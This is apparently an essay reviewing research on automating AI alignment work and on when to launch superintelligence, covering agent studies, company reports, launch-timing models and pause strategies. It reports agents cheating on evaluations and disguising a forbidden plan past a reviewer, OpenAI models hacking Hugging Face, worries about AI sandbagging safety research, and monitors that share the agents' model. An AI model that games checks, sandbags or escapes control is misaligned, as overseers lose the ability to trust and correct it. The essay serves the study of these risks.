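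The team also tried the method on a much larger system. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The early version then scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training. This is encouraging because a weaker model improved a stronger one. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten faults.

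### Answering open questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for running AI models and further credit for experiments. The researchers who had written the two papers then graded the results.

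They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no technical help. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents failed at deciding what to investigate and what the results meant. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests and finished with more than half of their budget for AI models unspent.

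Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models.

Both studies relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference between models cannot explain the contrast, but their tasks differed. Chen and colleagues had already decided which faults mattered, how to measure them and which side effects were unacceptable, while Kirgis and colleagues left most of the equivalent decisions to the agents. Leike drew a similar distinction in 2023 between running experiments and choosing them.

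One of Chen and colleagues' results seems to contradict this, because 30 automated searches that started from human ideas did about as well as 30 that chose their own starting points. But these agents were choosing among methods for raising a given score, so the result suggests that they need little human advice on how to reach a target and leaves open whether they can choose the target.

### What the companies report

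Anthropic says its AI now does much of the company's research and development. *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that the company rates tasks on a six-level scale. At the second-highest level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at that level rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. None of the work reached the top level, where no person is involved.

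The index depends on internal documents such as workplace messages, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the measurement. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced. Earlier, in a February risk report, Anthropic relied on a survey of how its staff used AI. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown that people answer such surveys unreliably.

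Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI also posted updates in early September on its own effort to automate research. In the post, OpenAI said it had paused some training after its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Anthropic's measures cover AI development in general, and most do not separate out safety research, but they are consistent with the two experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but was still much worse at choosing goals.

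### Whether people can trust the helpers

Carlsmith worries that a power-seeking AI system might deliberately do worse at safety research than at other work, because successful safety research would make the system easier to control. He also thinks that a system capable enough to help a great deal might already be able to overpower people. In that case, people would need to solve much of the alignment problem before they could safely ask for its help.

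Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents built training data that imitated the tests or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from a cheating attempt. Even so, the 2.4% includes only detected cheating, and the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The systems that approved the code and confirmed the cheating ran on the same model as the agents, so they could all have missed the same trick.

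People can read only a little of the work that thousands of AI agents do, so safety depends mostly on AI systems checking one another. According to Raj, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Software flagged roughly 100,000 records of their work each week for further review, and people received about 50 of the most serious cases.

### Errors that honest helpers could make

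In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI deliberately sabotages the research.

Their reason is that nobody can directly measure whether a very capable system would turn against people, since the only full test would be to give it the chance. Researchers instead use indirect tests, such as tests of honesty, and must judge what the results imply. If people make consistent mistakes in these judgements, training AI to win their approval will teach it to make mistakes they do not notice. AI may also make errors that nobody would think to look for. For example, Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

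They also worry about how people will combine many results. Suppose people start with a 50% estimate that a new system is secretly pursuing its own aims, and ten studies each halve the odds. If the studies are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten depend on one assumption about how AI systems work, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, the studies provide no evidence. Allowing for that possibility, the chance that the system is secretly pursuing its own aims is about 5%, or 50 times as high, even though nobody made a mistake in any individual study. Agents that share a model and training data are especially likely to share assumptions.

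Human researchers share assumptions too. For decades, physicists accepted that light travelled through an invisible ether, and they corrected the mistake because later experiments exposed it. If a mistake about alignment leads people to release a dangerous system, they may not get a chance to correct it. This objection also applies to human safety research, but automation makes it more serious by producing far more results than people can check.

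Checking can also remove much of the gain in speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had already become the bottleneck in Anthropic's programming by June. In the example of 300 researcher-years, suppose that checking is a fifth of the work and people do it no faster than before, while AI does the rest ten times as fast. Total output then rises only 3.6-fold, so half a year yields about 180 researcher-years. A team that waited would fall short of the 300 it needs, but a team that had already done 200 would finish.

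### Faster progress in the wrong direction

The danger in that example may be only half a year away because AI has sped up development. Suppose it would have been five years away at the old rate of progress, giving 100 people time for 500 researcher-years of work. If AI speeds up both development and safety research tenfold, they still do the equivalent of 500 researcher-years, so automation gains them nothing. If it speeds up development tenfold but safety research only fivefold, they do the equivalent of 250, which is less than the problem needs. Automation helps only if it speeds up safety research more than development, or if people slow development down.

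A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith's follow-up essay, thinks AI capabilities research will be easier to automate than alignment research, because companies can judge its progress by objective results such as revenue and can try again after failures. Alignment research depends on human judgement, which may be wrong, and some failures would be permanent. If this disadvantage is real, more effort on automated alignment could not remove it.

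Carlsmith replies in the essay that some alignment research is much easier to check than the rest. He would start with work that experiments or formal methods can test, do a huge amount of it, and use the results to automate the harder parts. Chen and colleagues' study is good evidence that the first step is possible. Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest that moving to harder questions will be difficult, at least with the models they tested.

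Companies also choose how much AI labour goes to safety and how much to development. In one week of July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. In the portion of that research and development carried out by AI, the share was about 12%. The company considers these estimates conservative, and some safety research needs little computing power. Still, if most AI labour continues to go to development, safety research will not get ahead just because AI labour is cheap.

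### How short the useful period may be

Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot", a period when AI can greatly improve safety but cannot yet overpower humanity. He is unsure whether it will exist. AI might become useful and dangerous at about the same time, or the sweet spot might pass too quickly to matter. People might also fail to get good safety research from systems that are capable of it.

People can lengthen the period by making AI less able to take over, for instance by protecting computer networks. They can also prepare to use the period well from its first day. Both kinds of work should be done before the period begins, and they are more useful the shorter people expect it to be.

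Researchers can also start using AI too early. Carlsmith mentions that they might waste time on automation that would have been much easier with slightly better models. A researcher who spends six months building software to work around a model's poor memory may find that the next model has no such problem.

### Work that becomes more valuable

AI labour makes some human work more valuable because AI can use it. In the example, if all 100 people spend a year on preparation, they give up 100 researcher-years of direct work. If their preparation brings the tenfold help forward by about 40 days without also bringing the danger forward, it makes up for the lost work. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly think getting AI's help even a few months sooner could be enormously useful. They suggest collecting good data on important problems and turning vague questions into well-defined ones.

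Preparation matters most when the problem is large. If the problem needs 3,000 researcher-years and the helpful period is long enough to solve it, a year of preparation only has to raise AI's output by about 4% to be as useful as another year of human research, because AI would do most of the work.

Evaluation methods are the clearest case. Chen and colleagues' agents could make progress only because people had spent years building tests for deception, sycophancy and the other faults. When the agents worked toward a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others, so having a variety of tests matters too. The agents would have had no score to improve for a fault that nobody knows how to measure. A researcher who creates several good tests for such a fault may contribute more than one who finds a slightly better remedy for a fault that already has good tests.

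Someone also has to find out whether AI can do the work that is hard to judge. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes and code from finished research projects, then comparing the agents' continuation of the work with what the human researchers did. Safety teams can help now by keeping their notes, including records of failed ideas and changes of plan. Teams could also hide errors in a collection of papers to see which errors reviewers miss.

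AI systems also build on published research. Almost all the agents' methods for sycophancy built on one approach that human researchers had published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29% to 21%. They ran each version only once, so the drop is weak evidence against the claim that later AI labour will far outweigh earlier human work.

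It is worth agreeing on how much independent evidence a company needs before it lets AI systems direct safety research, and doing so before AI produces results that companies want to believe. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly suggest naming in advance a trigger point for the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. AI could help draft such rules later, but by then a company that was ahead would have less reason to accept them.

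A commenter on Leike's proposal thought getting good research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing alignment research directly. He added that the two overlap, because working hard on alignment may be one of the best ways to learn how to automate it.

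## Delaying the technology to gain time for safety work

Companies and governments can give safety researchers more time by delaying a technology. The value of an extra year depends on how much the researchers reduce the risk in that time. Cutting the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 10% would make the year very valuable. If they ran out of ideas or could not study the systems that mattered, everyone would be exposed to other dangers for another year with little reduction in the technology's risk.

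Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war, builds up for as long as people stay in a dangerous situation. A step risk comes from a single event, such as the launch of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything). Delaying the launch gives people time to reduce the step risk, but state risks that a safe superintelligence might have removed keep building up in the meantime.

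### A rule for when to stop waiting

Damon Binder published a minimal model of this trade-off in 2021. It assumes that a safe superintelligence would end all other existential risks. Let b be the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, p the chance that a launch today would be catastrophic, and s the rate at which safety work reduces p. The chance that humanity survives until year t and then launches safely is:

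e^(−bt) × (1 − p)

Waiting a little longer loses b × (1 − p), because another catastrophe may come first. It gains s × p, because the launch becomes safer. The best time to launch is when the two are equal, which happens at:

p = b ÷ (b + s)

Binder writes that people should launch when the relative gain in the chance of a safe launch equals the background extinction rate. In symbols, this is sp ÷ (1 − p) = b, which rearranges to the same rule.

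Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year and launch risk falls at 10% a year. People should then launch when the launch risk reaches about 1%, which takes about 23 years if it starts at 10%. The first year of delay removes about one percentage point of launch risk and adds less than a tenth of a point of background risk. The last year removes only about a tenth as much launch risk as the first, which roughly equals the background risk it adds.

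When progress is slower, people should accept a higher risk. If progress is 3% a year, they should stop delaying once the risk falls to 3.2%. Binder was surprised by how easily taking a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity.

Binder was more worried about actors who care mainly about their own survival. A government that fears a nuclear attack might put its own background risk at 1% a year, which raises its stopping point to 9%. Starting from a 10% risk, it would wait one year, while humanity as a whole should wait 23. He therefore warned that sharing a safety technique could increase existential risk if it made a launch safe enough for such a government but not for everyone else. This is a danger only if the extra time would have changed something, such as by letting rivals reach an agreement. Otherwise the government would have launched a few years later at much the same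 risk.

A background risk of 0.1% a year is fairly high. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses Ord's estimates for the coming century, which are 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, the same for climate change and other environmental damage, and 1 in 10,000 each for pandemics and for all natural risks. Together they come to about 0.002% a year. If these were the only other dangers, Binder's rule would extend the 23-year wait to about 61 years. The larger dangers come from other new technologies, such as synthetic biology. A safe superintelligence could help people survive those technologies, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* describes this as the strongest argument for hurrying.

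The same report guesses that a launch in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research removes about one percentage point. If progress is that steady, people should wait the full 50 years unless other risks add more than about a point a year. In Binder's model, the yearly gain shrinks as the risk falls, so waiting stops being worthwhile sooner. Nobody has measured whether alignment research reduces the risk at a steady or a diminishing rate.

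### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers when to launch superintelligence from a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of people who already exist and gives no separate weight to future generations. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and ageing. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

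In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. After a safe launch, everyone would have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If a safe launch would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

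Bostrom then lets people wait while safety improves. The cost of waiting is now the ordinary chance of dying, which is 2.5% a year for someone with 40 years left on average. That is 25 times the extinction risk in Binder's example. The best moment to launch is when the risk reaches:

p = (0.025 − 0.0007) ÷ (0.025 + s)

The yearly death rate after a safe launch is 0.0007. The rate s is continuous, so s is 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% over a year and 0.69 if the risk halves.

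Suppose the launch risk is 20% today and falls by 10% a year. Bostrom's rule then gives a wait of eight months, and Binder's gives about 30 years. Both rules use the same assumptions about the technology and the pace of research, so the difference comes entirely from what Bostrom and Binder count as a loss. Binder sees no loss to humanity in a year when people die of old age and others are born, whereas Bostrom counts the one living person in 40 who loses the chance of a very long life that year.

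### Why fast and slow progress both shorten the wait

The waits in this table come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with one correction. For 1% progress and a 95% starting risk, the paper gives 14.3 years, but a reader who rebuilt the model found that the wait should be 31.4 years. The second column follows from the formula.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
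|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

When safety work progresses very slowly, people age while the risk barely falls, so they should accept a high risk now. When it progresses very fast, they should wait until the risk is low, which takes only a year or two. Long waits make sense only when progress is between these extremes and the starting risk is high.

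Bostrom tests several changes to these assumptions. Suppose the initial risk is 20% and safety progress is 10% a year. If people value each future year of life 3% less than the year before, the best wait rises from eight months to 2.6 years, because distant centuries of life count for less. If life after a safe launch is also twice as good, the best choice is to launch immediately. If people are also reluctant to gamble with the years they already have, the best wait is 1.1 years. Some such caution is realistic, since few people would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it.

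The best launch date also differs between people. The old and the sick may die before a safer launch, and the poor have less to lose, so in their own interests they should prefer an earlier date than someone young and comfortable. Bostrom notes that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favor an earlier launch.

### Building quickly and launching slowly

Safety progress is unlikely to be steady. Before a very capable system exists, researchers have to work on weaker ones and guess which results will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions, find its faults and perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects rapid progress at that point, then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

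In one of his scenarios the system is available today. If a launch would start with a 20% risk, his rates of progress imply:

| Period after the system exists | Yearly fall in risk | Launch risk at the end | Points removed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% | 20 |
| Next year | 25% | 10.5% | 3.5 |
| Next 5 years | 5% | 8.1% | 0.5 |
| After that | 2% | Falls slowly | Under 0.2 |

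An hour of delay at the start is worth about 40 times as much as an hour two years later. The best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years, just long enough to get the first two rounds of progress. It would be 3.6 months if the starting risk were 5%, and 6.3 years if the risk were 80%.

All three of these pauses end exactly when one period ends and the next begins. Bostrom's finding that the best pause often lasts months or a few years therefore depends heavily on the period lengths he chose. If the burst of progress lasted four years, the best pause could be much longer. Nobody has studied such a system, so there is no evidence yet for any particular length.

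Bostrom also considers what happens if people can choose how fast to build, and he advises building quickly and then pausing ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). Suppose the system would normally take five years to arrive, with safety improving by 5% a year in the meantime. If the risk starts at 20%, the best plan is to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Taking the five years to build it, as well as pausing, would lower the final risk from 10.5% to 8.1%, but each person would have about a 12% chance of dying before the benefits came.

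The advice changes if the aim is to protect humanity's whole future. Under Binder's background risk of 0.1% a year, those five years would add only about half a percentage point of existential risk and remove 2.4. If the system is already built and progress continues at the rates in the table, his rule would extend the pause from 1.3 years to about 33. The burst still makes the early months of the pause the most valuable, but its end no longer justifies ending the pause.

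The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate during it. If the yearly death rate doubled once such systems existed, for instance because people used them to make weapons, Bostrom's best pause from a 20% risk would fall from 1.3 years to about seven months. If a medical breakthrough made without superintelligence reduced the death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds, and people discounted the future by only 1.5% a year, the best pause would rise to about five years.

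### Letting test results set the date

A fixed pause makes sense only if people know how dangerous the system is. In Bostrom's last model, they don't know. The starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, with an average of 50%. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, researchers run a test, and the chance that the system fails the test equals its current risk.

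If we ignore the progress made before the first test, a single pass lowers the estimated risk from 50% to about 20%, and a single failure raises it to about 80%. The launch date should therefore depend on the test results, so the best plan is a policy that specifies what to do after each set of results.

In the scenario where the system is available today, the average wait under this policy is 1.4 years for a system with an initial risk of 1%, 4.9 years for 50%, and 8.9 years for 99%. Without tests, the best fixed pause is 3.9 years. Testing lengthens the average wait to about five years and cuts the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%.

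Tests sometimes make people less cautious. In a scenario where progress is faster later on, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raise the average risk at launch. People are still better off because they stop wasting years delaying systems that were probably safe. A company that announces a two-year pause whatever its tests find gives up this benefit.

Bostrom adds that testing helps only if the people in charge will act on the results. The tests must also measure danger accurately. A system capable of a treacherous turn could pass every test, and the policy would then lead people to launch the most dangerous system early. Even without that problem, his tests separate terrible systems from tolerable ones much better than they separate a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

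### Objections to the person-affecting view

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He set aside the impersonal view, which counts future generations. In 2003 he had argued that even very long delays can be worthwhile on that view if they reduce existential risk.

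One reader of the online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the choice of ethical view settles the answer in advance. If only living people matter, and only AI can save them from death, they should obviously take large risks on AI. The reader argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked extinction for a small chance of immortality. Another reader pointed out that living people also want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as for the world to continue after them.

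Bostrom replied that he does not hold the view as a complete ethics, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible position and is worth working out separately. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. His critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if none exist.

A commenter who sided with Bostrom cited a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants who were asked in the simplest way did not judge human extinction to be uniquely bad. This is some evidence that people ordinarily care little about the distant future. It doesn't show that they don't care at all, and a little concern is enough to change the result.

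The reader who found the error in the table calculated how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and 10% progress a year, the wait rises from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from about 1,120 years to 1,008, and by Bostrom's formula the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. This is the most useful of the criticisms, because it changes nothing else in the model and shows that the short waits depend on near-total indifference to future people.

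Other readers pointed out that AI could produce outcomes worse than death, for example if a few people used it to dominate everyone else permanently, which the models' count of years lived does not capture. They also noted that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that such medical progress would make a longer delay better, as his models show, but he does not estimate how likely it is.

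### Whether a late pause would hold

Bostrom's advice to build quickly works only if people can stop before the launch. He describes three ways they might do so:

- The leading company could use up its lead by pausing until a rival catches up. This needs no new authority and ends by itself.
- A government could impose a moratorium. It could last longer, but it might exempt the military or stay in force long after it had stopped being useful.
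- Several countries could agree to stop. That would leave fewer places for the work to continue, but would need strong enforcement, and some parties might cheat.

He thinks it is unclear which company is ahead and that any lead is a few months. By his figures, a lead of 3.6 months would allow time for the first burst of progress, which removes about 30% of the launch risk. A two-month lead would allow enough progress to remove 18%. Neither would leave time for the following year of research. If the leading company has no lead, the late pause depends entirely on governments or an agreement between rivals, when the technology is most valuable to whoever keeps going.

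That is the main argument for adding time earlier. A year added early produces less safety progress than a year added late, but people can be surer of getting the extra year. They can also use it to build what a late pause would need, such as inspection methods and agreements between governments, which nobody could set up in the week the system was finished. For example, Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, the two countries might suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

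Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called this year for an extra year or two. To see how much the timing of those years matters, suppose again that the launch risk is 20%. A year before the system exists cuts it by 10%, and a pause afterward follows the rates in the table above. If the late pause collapses, the launch happens at once and the burst of progress is lost. The final risk is then:

| Chance that a late pause holds | Two early years | One early, one late | Two late years |
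|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.2% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| 75% | 16.2% | 12.2% | 12.6% |
| 50% | 16.2% | 14.1% | 15.0% |
| 25% | 16.2% | 16.1% | 17.5% |
| 10% | 16.2% | 17.2% | 19.0% |

Even if a late pause is certain to hold, splitting the two years between an early and a late pause is almost as good as saving both for the late one, because most of the burst is over after one year. If there is any serious doubt that a late pause would hold, splitting them is better. Using both years early is best only if a late pause has less than about a one-in-four chance of holding. These figures treat that chance as fixed, but early work on inspection and agreements could raise it. If it rose from 25% to 50%, splitting the years would reduce the risk to 14.1% instead of 16.1%.

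An early pause could also lower that chance. Bostrom warns that if people pause too soon and conclude that it was pointless, they will be less willing to pause when it matters. Development might also move to less careful companies or countries. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance suddenly afterward, leaving researchers less time to study each new generation of systems. An early slowdown is more likely to avoid these problems if it covers the main competitors and limits hardware, though an agreement that broad is the hardest to reach.

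Work on secure test facilities has to be done before the system exists, which is another reason not to leave all safety work to the end. In Bostrom's models, the danger of AI escape arises at launch, so a system under study cannot cause the catastrophe. But OpenAI's AI models hacked Hugging Face although nobody had decided to let them loose on it. A much more capable system could escape during testing, in which case reaching that stage sooner would bring forward the danger as well as the safety research.

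### What the pauses of 2026 were for

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026. OpenAI's pause was a response to an accident, the Hugging Face attack, rather than a planned period of safety research. A company can still make good use of such a pause by repairing the barriers around its test systems. Those repairs make another escape less likely, but they do much less to prevent a future system from turning against people after they deliberately release it.

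The length of these pauses also limits what they could achieve. At Bostrom's rates, four weeks of ordinary progress before the crucial system exists removes less than 1% of the launch risk, while four weeks immediately after it exists would remove about 9%. The 2026 pauses are more valuable as practice, because they show that a leading company can stop some of its work without a law or treaty. That makes a short late pause more plausible, though stopping for a few weeks is far easier than giving up a lead for a year.

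The benefit of a pause depends as much on which work stops as on how long the pause lasts. Safety researchers often need to run experiments on the most capable models, so halting all work on those models halts their research too. A company that stops training stronger models but lets its safety teams keep testing the current ones makes more safety progress in the same time. If it also moves computing power from development to those teams during the pause, they can do more research in the time gained.

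## Dividing effort between periods

A community that doesn't know when the technology will arrive can use some of its effort to prepare for an early danger and keep the rest for a later one. How much it should use now depends on how likely the early danger is and how much more useful the later effort would be.

### A model with two periods

Suppose a community has a budget of 1. It uses a share x now and keeps 1 − x for later. With probability p, the danger arrives before anyone can use the later effort, so only x counts. Otherwise both parts count, and each unit of later effort is worth g units of present effort. The multiplier g combines everything that makes later effort more useful, such as better knowledge, investment returns and a larger community.

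With logarithmic returns, the community should make this as large as possible:

p × ln(x) + (1 − p) × ln(x + g(1 − x))

Moving a small amount of effort from later to now gains p ÷ x per unit if we count only the early case. It loses (1 − p)(g − 1) ÷ (x + g(1 − x)) in the late case. The best split makes the gain and the loss equal, which happens at:

x = pg ÷ (g − 1)

If this comes to more than 1, the community should use everything now.

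With p at 20% and g at 3, the best share to use now is 30%. The community then has 0.3 units of work if the danger comes early and 2.4 units (0.3 + 3 × 0.7) if it comes late. The share is larger than the 20% chance of early arrival because present work also helps in the late case.

Making later effort more productive lowers the early share only slightly. If early research is worth a tenth of later research, as Ord guessed in 2014, g is 10 and the early share is 22%. If AI labour makes later effort a hundred times as productive, the early share is 20.2%. However large g becomes, the early share never falls below p. Under logarithmic returns, a tenfold increase in productivity adds the same benefit whatever the later total already is, so the community has almost no reason to move more of its budget to the later period. When g is large, present work is also a negligible part of the later total,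 so the two periods are nearly separate problems, and the community should divide its budget between them in proportion to their probabilities.

At the other extreme, the community should use everything now if g is at most 1 ÷ (1 − p), or 1.25 in the example. It has only an 80% chance of being able to use a later unit, so a later unit worth 1.25 present units is worth one present unit on average. A fund that earns 5% a year for five years has a g of about 1.28, just above this limit. If investment returns were the only reason to wait, the fund should spend 92% now.

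### How the split depends on the returns

The result changes a great deal if returns are not logarithmic. This table gives the best share to use now when p is 20%, again using isoelastic curves (a higher η means that returns diminish faster):

| Value of later effort (g) | η = 0.5 | η = 1 (logarithmic) | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 12% | 40% | 67% |
| 3 | 5% | 30% | 62% |
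| 10 | 0.8% | 22% | 67% |
| 100 | Under 0.1% | 20% | 84% |

The first row is the same for every curve because a community that uses everything now has the same total in both cases. In the rows below, when returns diminish slowly, it is best to put nearly everything into the later period, where it produces the most work. When returns diminish quickly, the worst outcome is having very little work done if the danger comes early, and a very productive later period needs only a small part of the budget.

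The rule that the share never falls below p therefore holds for logarithmic returns but fails when returns diminish more slowly. Logarithmic returns also imply that doing no early work is infinitely bad, which is unrealistic for a field that has already done some. If a problem needs a large minimum of work, a small early share may achieve nothing, which is why saving for late arrival was sometimes better in Cook and Corlouer's model.

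Moderate mistakes do little harm under logarithmic returns. With g at 3, using 20% now instead of 30% does as much harm as losing about 2% of the budget. Using 50% is like losing 4%, using 10% is like losing 9%, and using everything now is like losing 37%. The choice between 25% and 40% therefore makes little difference in this model.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord asks how people should plan when the arrival date is deeply uncertain. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three to 100 years away. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

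He has two reasons for such a wide range. Well-informed people disagree, so anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that many equally capable people are wrong. Many of those people also have wide ranges. At the time, for example, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050.

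Ord converted that forecast into American presidential terms, with a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

Ord rejects waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because he expects it to clear only when events are already under way. He recommends hedging, which means giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify. The two-period model supports this. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, and at that probability, with g at 3, the best share of effort to spend in the present period is 30%.

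Ord also wants people to keep doing work that takes years to produce results, such as founding a research field, training students or building a career in government. In 2009 he and Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members. Ord nearly didn't write his 2020 book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, because he feared AI might arrive too soon, but many people working on these risks have told him that it inspired them to start.

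A new book would need about five years to have much effect. Ord's forecast implies a one in five chance that this would be too late, which reduces the book's expected value by 20%. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he said that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value this way. That loss matters little if the project would otherwise do ten or 100 times as much good as the alternative.

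A project with a 20% chance of coming too late has to be at least 1.25 times as valuable as one that pays off now. The multiple rises to two if the chance is 50%, and to five if it is 80%. Ord's tenfold projects would be valuable enough in all three cases, but few projects are that good. He also accepts that the present neglect of safety work can matter more than the chance of finishing too late. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for both effects.

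Effort kept for later should also be flexible, because the world will have changed. By 2035, other companies may lead AI, China may make its own advanced chips, and widespread unemployment may have made voters much more supportive of regulation. Ord thinks people who take these possibilities seriously should be less willing to compromise their principles to please whoever runs the leading companies and governments today. He told Wiblin that trying to build an alternative in Europe would be pointless if AI were two years away, but might be the most important project if AI were ten years away.

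### Whether the field already leans toward early dates

Ord thinks governments hedge far too little against early arrival. He compares a minister for AI to someone responsible for a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the first group is right, and it should also start the slower work of building earthworks to divert the lava. Disagreement among experts doesn't justify the minister picking the most convenient date.

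He thinks people who already work on AI safety have the opposite problem. They hedge strongly against early arrival and may even be betting on it. He says he isn't sure, because it is hard to see everything the field is doing. McAleese's count doesn't settle the question, since it groups people by organisation and type of research, not by the arrival date they are preparing for.

Ryan Greenblatt replied to Ord's essay that he agreed with much of it but still thought most people should focus on early scenarios, or at least most of the people who do the best work. He gave several reasons:

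- Plans are easier to design for a world that still resembles today's.
- Early arrival is riskier, so there is more risk to remove.
- People may think more clearly about close, concrete problems.
- Work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, but work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early.

To see how much the last reason matters, suppose a fraction τ of present work remains useful in the late case. The best share is then pg ÷ (g − τ). With Ord's 20% for p and g at 3, the share is 20% if no present work remains useful, 24% if half does and 30% if all of it does. Greenblatt is probably right that much of this work would remain useful, but that alone can't justify putting most people on it.

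His forecast makes a larger difference. With his 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years, the model's share rises from 30% to 75%. This comparison exaggerates their disagreement, because full automation of research could come before transformative AI. Even so, much of their dispute about the portfolio comes from disagreeing about when transformative AI will arrive.

If early work also removes three times as much risk for reasons other than neglect, the model treats Ord's 20% as if it were 43%, and the best share becomes 64%. Someone can therefore accept Ord's forecast and still reach Greenblatt's conclusion. The factor of three must exclude neglect because the logarithmic curve already accounts for it.

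People who can't decide between two forecasts can average them. The average of 20% and 50% is 35%, which gives a share of 52.5%, halfway between the shares for the two forecasts. Ord similarly says that people could do much worse than to combine several experts' views. But the forecasts should be up to date. Ord published his before METR's November report, and if the chance of early arrival is now above two-thirds, all effort should go to the present under the model unless g is more than 3.

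Michael Dickens disputes Ord's claim that the field hedges well. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (Dickens, 2025) lists problems that would remain even if AI systems did what people intended, including permanent mass unemployment, the welfare of AI systems and the misuse of AI by malevolent people. The usual plan for these problems is more research. In a comment on Ord's essay, Dickens wrote that he had seen almost no research reports on them that explain how anyone would finish in time if AI came soon. He thinks the best answer in that case is to pause AI, and that the field puts too little effort into gaining time.

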